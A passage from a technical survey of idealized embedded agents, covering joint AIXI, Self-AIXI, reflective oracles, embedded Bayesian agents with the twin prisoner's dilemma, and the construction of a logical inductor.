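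Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. The two-button example suggests a possible reason. In a deterministic world, a single wrong prediction can refute a hypothesis that left no room for error, however well it accounted for the actions. If the percepts are noisy, success with the actions can make up for a long run of mediocre predictions about rewards. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the prior learns, and Wyeth and Hutter would want fast convergence to match what is known about AIXI.

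Neither theorem covers the actions that joint AIXI would choose. The hostile sequence cannot be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce anything like it. If it always chose 1 in the copying environment, the history would be a string of ones, which M learns to predict. But nobody has proved that it would do this, or that it learns to behave well in reasonable environments generally. The evidence against joint AIXI is therefore weaker than the idea's poor reputation suggests, although Wyeth himself considers it a worse theory of intelligence than AIXI.

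Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that might avoid the problem. It keeps the joint hypotheses about actions and percepts, but reweights them only by how well they predict percepts given the actions. For the two buttons, it would expect a reward with probability 0.5 after either action. Its hypotheses include joint AIXI's whole prior and ordinary environments of the kind AIXI considers, so it always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either agent would give them. Wyeth and Hutter call this definition "arguably more natural" but do not develop it into an agent.

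Joint AIXI makes little use of its ability to predict itself. When it plans, it assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step, as AIXI does. It uses predictions of its own actions only to weigh hypotheses, and it ignores actions it has not yet taken but intends to take, so a plan to press A tomorrow does not raise the reward it expects today.

### Prediction in place of planning

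Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that uses such predictions to decide. Their Self-AIXI is uncertain about which policy it is running. It starts with a class P of policies and a prior weight for each, and predicts its own next action with the mixture

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a_t\mid h)$$

After each action, every policy's weight ω is multiplied by the probability it gave to that action, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The mixture ζ is the agent's self-model. A second mixture, ξ, covers environments, as in AIXI. The agent then takes the action

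$$\pi_S(h):=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here Q is the discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a now and then acts as its self-model predicts. Unlike Hutter's formula, this one maximizes only over the present action and uses the self-model to predict the later ones.

The agent can still improve. The action it selects is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the average action its self-model predicts. Once that action is part of the history, the self-model learns to predict slightly better behaviour. This also changes the estimated values of earlier actions, because they depend on what the agent expects to do later.

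MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, similarly searches through possible continuations of a game and trains a neural network to predict the moves that the search favours. Researchers call this distillation, and Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI as a theoretical model of it. They also compared small approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three of the five environments and equally well in the other two.

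The original paper is inconsistent about what the agent learns from the action it is considering. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two policies, one that always takes A and one that always takes B. If it takes A now, it should expect to keep taking A, but one of the equations for Q leaves the two policies equally likely until the action is part of the history. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, consider this a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the original paper. Their definition updates on the present action, so Self-AIXI treats that action as evidence about its own future behaviour.

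### Separate beliefs about self and world

Self-AIXI assumes that policies and environments are independent, since its prior weight for each pair is the product of their separate weights. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its percepts change only the weights of environments, so it never treats its own action as evidence about which environment it is in.

For the two buttons, Self-AIXI would consider two policies, one that prefers A and one that prefers B, and two environments, one generous and one stingy. That makes four combinations, each with weight 1/4. One of them, an agent that favours A in a stingy world, is missing from joint AIXI's two hypotheses. Pressing A raises the weight of the A-preferring policy to 0.9, but the weight of the generous environment stays at 0.5, so the agent still expects a reward with probability 0.5 whichever button it presses.

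Joint AIXI's single prior is more general. It includes the independent case among its hypotheses, along with worlds in which the same cause shapes both the agent's behaviour and its rewards. Self-AIXI rules these out. At a first meeting with an exact copy of itself, its choice would not tell it which kind of opponent it faced. Over many rounds, it could still learn that the copy's moves match its own, because an environment may let the percept depend on the latest action. It would then treat the match as something that its action brings about. (This follows from the form of the two mixtures; Catt and colleagues do not discuss copies.)

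Catt and colleagues see the separation as an advantage because one can inspect the agent's self-model without untangling it from its world model. Meulemans and colleagues object that an agent built this way has a self-model but does not consider itself part of its environment. Wyeth similarly says that Self-AIXI makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency. But the separation may matter less for richer classes of hypotheses. Wyeth argues that if both agents' hypotheses can consult a shared reflective oracle, their priors assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor.

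### Whether Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI

Although Self-AIXI does not plan, its performance can approach AIXI's. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best value achievable under ξ goes to zero over the histories it generates.

One assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the policy Self-AIXI follows belongs to the class P from which it builds its self-model. Catt and colleagues give no example of such a class, but Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor construct one with reflective oracles.

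Their other assumption, that the agent is "sensible off-policy", concerns actions it does not usually take. The agent's shortfall after a history is the gap between the best possible value and its own value. The assumption requires the average shortfall after the worst action, the one that makes this average largest, to be less than 1/γ times the average shortfall after the agent's usual actions, where γ is the discount per step. With γ = 0.9, it must be less than about 1.11 times as large.

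An example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor shows how this can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives only a 0.4 probability to swimming after a jump, the agent values jumping at 0.4 and stays where it is. It would in fact swim if it were in the water, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. But it never jumps, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will choose well later and therefore values the jump at 1.

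Catt and colleagues conjecture that their assumption holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reply that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth also argues that the assumption essentially presupposes the conclusion, because it amounts to knowing the outcome of an action without ever having tried it. He tried to replace it with an explicit condition that the agent almost fully trusts itself, but has since marked his theorem as broken because the proof overlooked that the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

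The agent's self-doubt is sometimes justified, which is a reason not to remove it by making the agent plan ahead as AIXI does. Besides the example of the overheating hardware, Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, but an agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

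Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the disputed assumption in a different way. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ at each step, and otherwise chooses as before. Every action therefore has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so the agent keeps gathering evidence about how it behaves after actions it would not otherwise choose. Still assuming a grain of truth, they prove that the agent's value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible in the true environment, where the size of the margin depends on τ.

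This is the most convincing convergence result for Self-AIXI so far, but random actions are risky. On the island, the agent will sometimes jump by accident and discover that it swims, but it may also sink by accident. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy from its current history onwards, and a drowned agent meets that standard because no policy could do better. Catt and colleagues had settled for the weaker criterion of convergence in expectation. They cite a proof that agents which are certain to converge to the optimal policy are also certain to die.

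### Learning one's own values

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an earlier design that predicts the value of the agent's actions directly, without modeling which actions will follow. The design is motivated by a problem for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent should be able to see that a faster processor would help it, but it cannot work out what it would do with one, because that calculation needs the faster processor.

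Hibbard proposes that the agent learn from experience how its resources affect its results. In chess, for example, a program's playing strength rises fairly regularly with the number of moves it searches ahead, so one can estimate how well an improved program will play before building it.

At time t, the agent looks back over its history and calculates how well things went from each earlier step i:

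$$v_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here u(h_j) is the utility at step j, and the denominator scales up the finite sum to account for future steps. The agent adds these values to its record of observations and looks for the program that best explains both together, favouring shorter programs. This program predicts the value of each possible next action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value. The agent never looks more than one action ahead, so it doesn't need to assume anything about what it will be like later.

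Unlike Self-AIXI, Hibbard's agent has one model for itself and its environment. Because the agent favours shorter programs, its model will tend to explain its own improvements and other agents' improvements in the same way, so the agent can learn from upgrades it has only seen others make. Its most recent values are unreliable, though, because the value for the latest step is just that step's utility, scaled up. An upgrade that lowers utility at first will therefore look like a mistake until enough of its benefits have arrived.

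Hibbard sees no circularity in an agent that models its own calculations, because with a limited history and limited resources it will learn only an approximate model. This argument is reasonable for a practical design, but he gives no proof that the agent will act well.

Kim and Lee do have such a proof for a similar agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It learns to predict the discounted reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. The proof again requires a grain of truth, which here means that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct predictor of the rewards that follow its actions.

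## Reflective oracles: agents that fit inside their own hypothesis class

The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI and for Kim and Lee's agents all assume a grain of truth, which AIXI lacks because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. More computing power alone does not fix this. Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence with the universal prior, needs a way to avoid waiting for hypotheses that will produce no more output. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program will stop, would provide one. But the oracle covers only ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses it is no longer an ordinary program, so the predictor is still outside its own hypothesis class. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) avoids this problem with an oracle that also covers programs that consult the oracle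 itself.

### An oracle that may randomize

Each query to the oracle O names a program T, an input x and a probability p. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may choose at random. Leike and colleagues call it reflective if, for every query,

$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

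where T^O is the program T running with access to O, and the right-hand sides hold with certainty.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. This definition lets it give either answer, or randomize, for p in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses a stricter version, in which the oracle has a single threshold q from 0.3 to 0.5. It returns yes below q and no above q, and can randomize only at q. The oracle thus treats the program as if it output 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The missing probability that makes M a semimeasure disappears because the oracle assigns it to one output or the other.

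An oracle with fixed answers would run into a version of the liar paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a is above 1/2, the oracle must always return yes, which makes 1 − a equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − a is below 1/2, the oracle must always return no, which makes 1 − a equal to 1, also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. This is consistent because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows any answer in that case.

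An oracle must satisfy such conditions for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves that one exists with a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to show that games have equilibria. The freedom to randomize also limits what the oracle can do. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide which programs halt.

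### One program, three consistent answers

Now change the program so that it outputs whatever the oracle returns about it. It outputs 1 with probability a, the same probability with which the oracle returns yes. If a is above 1/2, the oracle must always return yes, and a = 1 is consistent. If a is below 1/2, it must always return no, and a = 0 is consistent as well. So is a = 1/2. The definition allows all three values, and nothing in the program favours one of them. (This follows directly from the two conditions.)

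A world that contains this program will therefore develop differently under different oracles, even though its code is the same. The choice of oracle can also affect how agents play a game. Suppose two drivers each pick a side of the road, and both do well only if they pick the same side. Both driving on the left, both driving on the right, and both flipping a coin are all Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle under which their agents play it.

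The oracle has even more freedom with programs that never halt on any input, because it can assign any probabilities to their outputs. Its answers about these programs could encode an arbitrary infinite sequence, even an uncomputable one, which other programs could read by querying the oracle. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor conclude that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes all of them computable, because there are only countably many programs.

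All reflective oracles make the ordinary computable distributions available, but it is an open question whether they have anything else in common. Theorems about reflective oracles typically assume a fixed oracle. They describe a family of ideal agents, one for each oracle, and none of the theorems determines which oracle an agent should have.

### Building reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor start with prediction. A hypothesis is a program that takes the bits so far, may query the oracle, and returns the next bit. They first turn each program into one that always halts. The new program flips a coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer for p = 1/2. On tails, it moves p to 1/4 if that answer was no or to 3/4 if it was yes, and flips again. This is a binary search for the threshold q, and the new program outputs 1 with probability q.

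The predictor then draws one of these programs at random, with shorter programs more likely. It calculates the probability that the program would have produced the bits so far, and keeps the program with that probability. Otherwise it draws again. When it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. Programs that fit the past are kept more often, so the output has the same probabilities as Bayes' rule would give. The procedure is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses.

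Suppose the world always outputs the bit to which this predictor assigns a lower probability. An ordinary deterministic predictor would be wrong every time. Reflective Solomonoff induction instead converges to a probability of 1/2 for each bit, which is correct because the oracle then answers the world's query about the predictor at random.

An agent also has to choose. In a simple example from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15. Let W(a) be the outcome of action a, and let u be a utility between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability

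$$\tfrac12\,\big[\,u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1\,\big]$$

and makes a single query about whether this probability is above 1/2. With u = 1 for $20 and u = 0.75 for $15, it is 0.375. The oracle returns 0, and the agent takes action 0. If W contains other agents, each u(W(a)) becomes an expectation, and the query still works. The agent never has to simulate the others, so two agents that reason about each other do not get stuck in an endless loop. If both actions have exactly the same expected utility, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is optimal.

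Reflective AIXI applies this method to long-run reward. The environments in its hypothesis class are programs with access to the oracle, weighted by simplicity. Leike and colleagues prove that the mixture of these environments is also in the class, and that a program with access to the oracle can compute an optimal policy for the mixture. The class therefore includes worlds that contain reflective AIXI, or several copies of it.

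The hostile environment from the proof that AIXI is incomputable, which pays the agent only once it departs from its own calculated choice, is now in the class too. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the agent knows that it is in this world. If its policy chooses A with probability s, taking A produces a mismatch with probability 1 − s and taking B produces one with probability s. An agent with s above 1/2 would do better to take B, and one with s below 1/2 would do better to take A, so only s = 1/2 is consistent. The agent flips a coin, differs from the calculated action half the time and soon collects its reward. (Leike and colleagues do not work through this case; it follows from their definitions.)

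### Limit-computability

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it gives no method for finding an oracle. Leike and colleagues supply a search method that works through a list of all possible queries. At stage k, the search has a table of answers to the first k queries, where each answer is a probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those queries for at most k steps each, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether the table violates either condition. If the table passes, the search extends it to the next query with finer rounding. If no extension passes, the search goes back and changes an earlier choice.

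Each level has only finitely many tables to try, so the search returns to it only finitely often. The tables eventually settle on a reflective oracle, so that oracle and the optimal policies that use it are limit-computable.

Leike and Hutter proved that exact AIXI is not limit-computable. Reflective AIXI is therefore easier to approximate than the original, even though its hypothesis class includes all computable environments and many others. This is partly because the oracle breaks exact ties, so the agent never has to confirm that two actions have the same value.

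### What a grain of truth secures

Reflective agents that repeatedly play a known game and observe each other's moves learn to predict each other. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium, but for decades nobody had a large class of strategies that met the grain-of-truth condition. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2016 that reflective oracles would meet it. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor later proved this in full for repeated games, and they acknowledge that the 2016 paper had not.

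When the agents don't know which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues imagine that the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could easily do better. Each has a prior that gives positive weight to the true world, but also a very high probability to zero reward forever after any departure from its routine. Neither player departs, so neither learns that departing is safe.

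Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, such agents converge to strategies that are each probably within ε of a best response, even if the agents start without knowing that other players exist. These agents explore more than a Bayesian agent would, which carries risks like those of Kim and Lee's random actions.

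The convergence results also rely on the players sharing an oracle. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that with small random changes to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt.

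That answers the mathematical objection, but it means the oracle coordinates the players' beliefs with perfect precision. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor themselves find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that predicts itself and, they speculate, perhaps for members of a common culture.

### Beliefs about universes

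Reflective AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, but the agent isn't fully part of the world each hypothesis describes, because its own current action is still an external input. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano simply assume that the agent has a program W(a) for what would happen if its decision-making component output a. Demski and Garrabrant said that a closed universe has no place for such an input.

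Meulemans and colleagues remove the slot by giving their *embedded Bayesian agents* beliefs about universes. A universe is a joint description of the agent's policy and everything else, including other agents and how they learn. The agent predicts its own actions and percepts with one mixture, as joint AIXI does. It then chooses its actions either by planning ahead or, like Self-AIXI, by relying on its predictions of its later actions.

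If the true universe has positive weight, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins rules out a lasting error like joint AIXI's with the two buttons. With probability 1, the agent's predictions for the entire future converge to the true probabilities, and a version of this holds even if the universe keeps changing.

It is difficult to ensure that the true universe has positive weight. Suppose the best policy for one agent is outside the other agent's hypothesis class. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may now be outside the first agent's class. Adding that policy to the first agent's class starts the cycle again. To avoid this cycle, the class must already contain the policies that are best for agents with beliefs over that class.

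Meulemans and colleagues construct such a class with their *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include universes with agents that use this same predictor. They prove that it exists and present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. The predictor is itself self-referential, whereas in the earlier construction a predictor consults a self-referential oracle. Agents in a universe consult the inductor to decide what to do. The hypotheses still include all computable universes.

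### The twin prisoner's dilemma

When a single mixture covers both agent and world, the agent's action can be evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues consider this reasonable because agents often have what they call functional similarities. Several AI systems may run on the same base model, and agents with different origins may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. An agent that takes these similarities into account follows evidential decision theory.

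The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent that follows causal decision theory treats its twin's move as fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, so defecting is better for every c. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's agents reason this way, so they defect even against exact copies of themselves.

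An evidential agent asks what each of its own moves would indicate. Let p be the probability that the twin makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if

$$3p > 5-4p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\tfrac57\approx 0.71$$

An agent that is certain its twin will make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it thinks the probability of a match is 0.6, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects.

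Whether evidential reasoning is right here is one of the oldest disputes in decision theory. Its defenders point out that twins who reason evidentially get 3 each, while causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal decision theorists answer that once the twin has settled on its move, defecting scores higher whichever move that is. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential reasoners, arguing in part that the link between the two moves need not be an extra assumption, since they derive it from the simplicity prior.

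### Why simplicity links self and world

A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe one and reuse the description for the other. A program for a universe with two unrelated agents has to describe both, so it is longer and has less weight. Meulemans and colleagues turn this into a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For policies π and environments ν with joint weights w(π, ν), it is

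$$I=\sum_{\pi,\nu} w(\pi,\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

and it equals zero exactly when the two are independent. They prove that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment is always positive. Self-AIXI sets it to zero by assumption.

As an invented example, suppose the agent and its opponent each run one of two equally complex programs, one that cooperates and one that defects. If reusing a program saves s bits, a universe in which both run the same program has 2^s times the weight of one in which they run different programs, so the probability of a match is 2^s / (2^s + 1). If s is 1, this probability is 2/3 and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The agent still defects, because 2/3 is below the threshold of 5/7. If s is 2, the probability is 4/5, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, and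 the agent cooperates.

The theorem therefore guarantees a link between self and world, but the link may be too weak for cooperation. The number of bits saved depends on the universal machine that defines program length, and a single bit can reverse the decision, at least before the agent has gathered much evidence. Mutual information is also positive if agents reliably do the opposite of each other. The proof does rebut the objection that an agent must be confused if it treats its own choice as evidence about others, because under a simplicity prior over universes, complete independence is the special assumption that would need a defence.

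### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its own strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with two concepts that allow for similarity between agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its behaviour correlates with others' behaviour. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response given the agents' true similarities instead of their beliefs. Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth provably converge to within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

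The twins can illustrate the difference. Suppose they always make the same move, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives a weight of 0.2 to the true hypothesis that its twin will match it, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that its twin always defects. Both hypotheses assign the same small probability to the agent itself cooperating. The agent expects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects, and its twin does too. Both hypotheses predicted this equally well, so their weights don't change, and the same thing happens in every later round. Each agent responds correctly to beliefs that predict everything it ever observes, yet it would get 3 by cooperating, because its twin would cooperate too.

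Like the agent on the island, each twin can remain wrong indefinitely about an action it does not take, even when its hypothesis class includes the twin itself.

### Evidential choice with a reflective oracle

Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* defines a closely related agent that uses a reflective oracle. It applies reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, or rOSI, to the joint sequence of actions and percepts. If ρ is the resulting mixture and h is the history so far, the agent takes the action

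$$a_t := \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \;\Big|\; h\,a\Big]$$

where γ is the discount per step. It conditions on the action it is considering, as joint AIXI does, but it uses ρ to predict its own later actions instead of assuming that they will be the best ones. It can therefore expect that damage to its hardware will change what it does.

The agent can compare two actions with a single oracle query, so a program with access to the oracle can compute the agent's policy. ρ already includes every universe that combines this policy with a world such a program can compute. This gives the agent the grain of truth that joint AIXI lacks, without Self-AIXI's assumption that self and world are independent.

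It also avoids the division by zero in the example of the five- and ten-dollar notes, since a universal mixture gives every available action some positive probability. The problem of the cosmic ray remains, however. If the agent almost always takes the ten, the hypotheses that gain most weight when it considers taking the five are those in which it behaves out of character. Its estimate of what the five would bring then depends on what else is unusual about those worlds. (This is an inference from the formula.)

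### Unlimited computation

The main objection to all of these agents is that nobody could run them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so an agent that needs one can only be part of an imaginary world whose physics supplies it. This is an odd result for a theory meant to treat the agent as part of its own world.

The usual reply is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the agent as closely as we like. This is true, but we never know when the answers have settled, and the number of possible answer tables grows extremely fast. With ten queries and answers in multiples of 2^(−10), there are 1,025^10 tables, or about 10^30.

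Another difficulty is that, at every finite stage, the approximation's answers about its own current calculation are arbitrary. This follows from how Leike and colleagues define the search. At stage k, the search runs each program for at most k steps, but the program that carries out stage k takes many more steps because it has to run all the others. If a query is about this program, the search stops running it before it produces any output, so neither condition applies and any answer passes the check. Soares found a similar gap in programs that consider only worlds with a limited number of computation steps, and reflective oracles close it only in the limit.

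Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano offer a better defence, that the idealization separates two problems. Real agents have limited computing power, and there is no clean boundary between them and their environments. Removing the first limitation helps show which difficulties come from the second. Reflective oracles have succeeded by this standard, because with them an ideal reasoner no longer has to be more powerful than everything it reasons about, provided it can randomize.

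The reflective oracle method cannot describe how an agent should reason about a calculation it has not had time to finish. A reflective oracle immediately answers every question about another agent's program, but a real agent has to guess. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor concluded that real systems will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors.

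## Logical induction: beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing time

A reasoner that is part of the world often has to act before it can finish a calculation relevant to its decision. Suppose a machine is about to print whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. The reasoner knows the machine's program and has nothing left to observe, but it still doesn't know what the machine will print. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call this logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). Thinking longer can remove it, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin has landed.

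Probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. If A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It would have to know every theorem it can state, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

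A reasoner could instead hold no opinion until it finds a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove, within a time limit, that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot has no way to treat an unproved statement as likely.

The reasoner's own output is even harder to predict. The reasoner cannot learn what it will output next by simulating itself, because a full simulation takes at least as long as the thinking it is meant to predict. More time would not always help either. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between option a₀, which pays 1/2 for certain, and option a₁, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and it should choose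 a₁. If it knows that it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth nothing and it should choose a₀. So no deterministic agent can know everything that follows from its own code and also always take the better option. Reflective oracles avoid such contradictions by randomizing, while logical induction drops the requirement that the reasoner know every logical consequence of what it knows.

### Prices as beliefs

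Logical induction represents a reasoner's beliefs as prices in an imagined market, which has a share for every sentence in the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Prices change once a day, and the price P_n(φ) of the sentence φ on day n is the reasoner's degree of belief in φ. A price of 75 cents means 75% confidence.

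A slow process of deduction outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, in agreement with the theorems output so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still contain a contradiction that the process has not yet deduced.

A trader is a program that places an order each day to buy and sell shares at that day's prices. It has to produce its order in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The amounts in the order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but they must vary continuously with them. To value what a trader holds on day n, one can pick any world that is plausible on that day and count each share as worth $1 or nothing there. A trader T exploits the market if the set of all these valuations

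$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed sum and gains without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has spent at most $15 by then, and every later purchase brings a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market. A trader can also exploit the market with sentences that deduction never settles. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together, and they are worth at least $10 in every world that agrees with the theorem.

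The criterion relaxes a standard from an old argument for the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti and others held that a person's beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could offer a set of bets that are each acceptable given those beliefs but together lose the person money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can construct such bets just by knowing a theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookmakers that run in polynomial time, and they allow the reasoner a finite total loss.

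A hypothesis in AIXI's sense must predict every percept the agent will receive, whereas a trader can bet on the one pattern it has found and ignore all other sentences. The theorems about logical inductors therefore don't require the grain-of-truth assumption, on which most results about AIXI's variants depend.

### Constructing the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by constructing one. Their algorithm starts with a list of traders. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list includes a trader for every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs a trader's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order by then, the trader places it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears on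 this list. The kth trader starts on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many traders each day.

Next, the algorithm caps the traders' losses. It copies each trader once for every whole-number budget of b dollars, and scales down a copy's order whenever that order could take the copy's losses beyond b in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed sum, so its copies with large enough budgets trade exactly as it does.

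The algorithm then adds all the copies together into a single trading firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b}=2$$

dollars. If one copy gains without limit, the others cannot cancel its gains, so the firm gains without limit too. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

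The proof that they exist uses a rule for adjusting a trial set of prices. The rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at the trial prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. (The existence proofs for reflective oracles and for the reflective universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues also rest on fixed points.) At these prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through rational ones until it finds a set at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. These gains total at most a dollar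 over all days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

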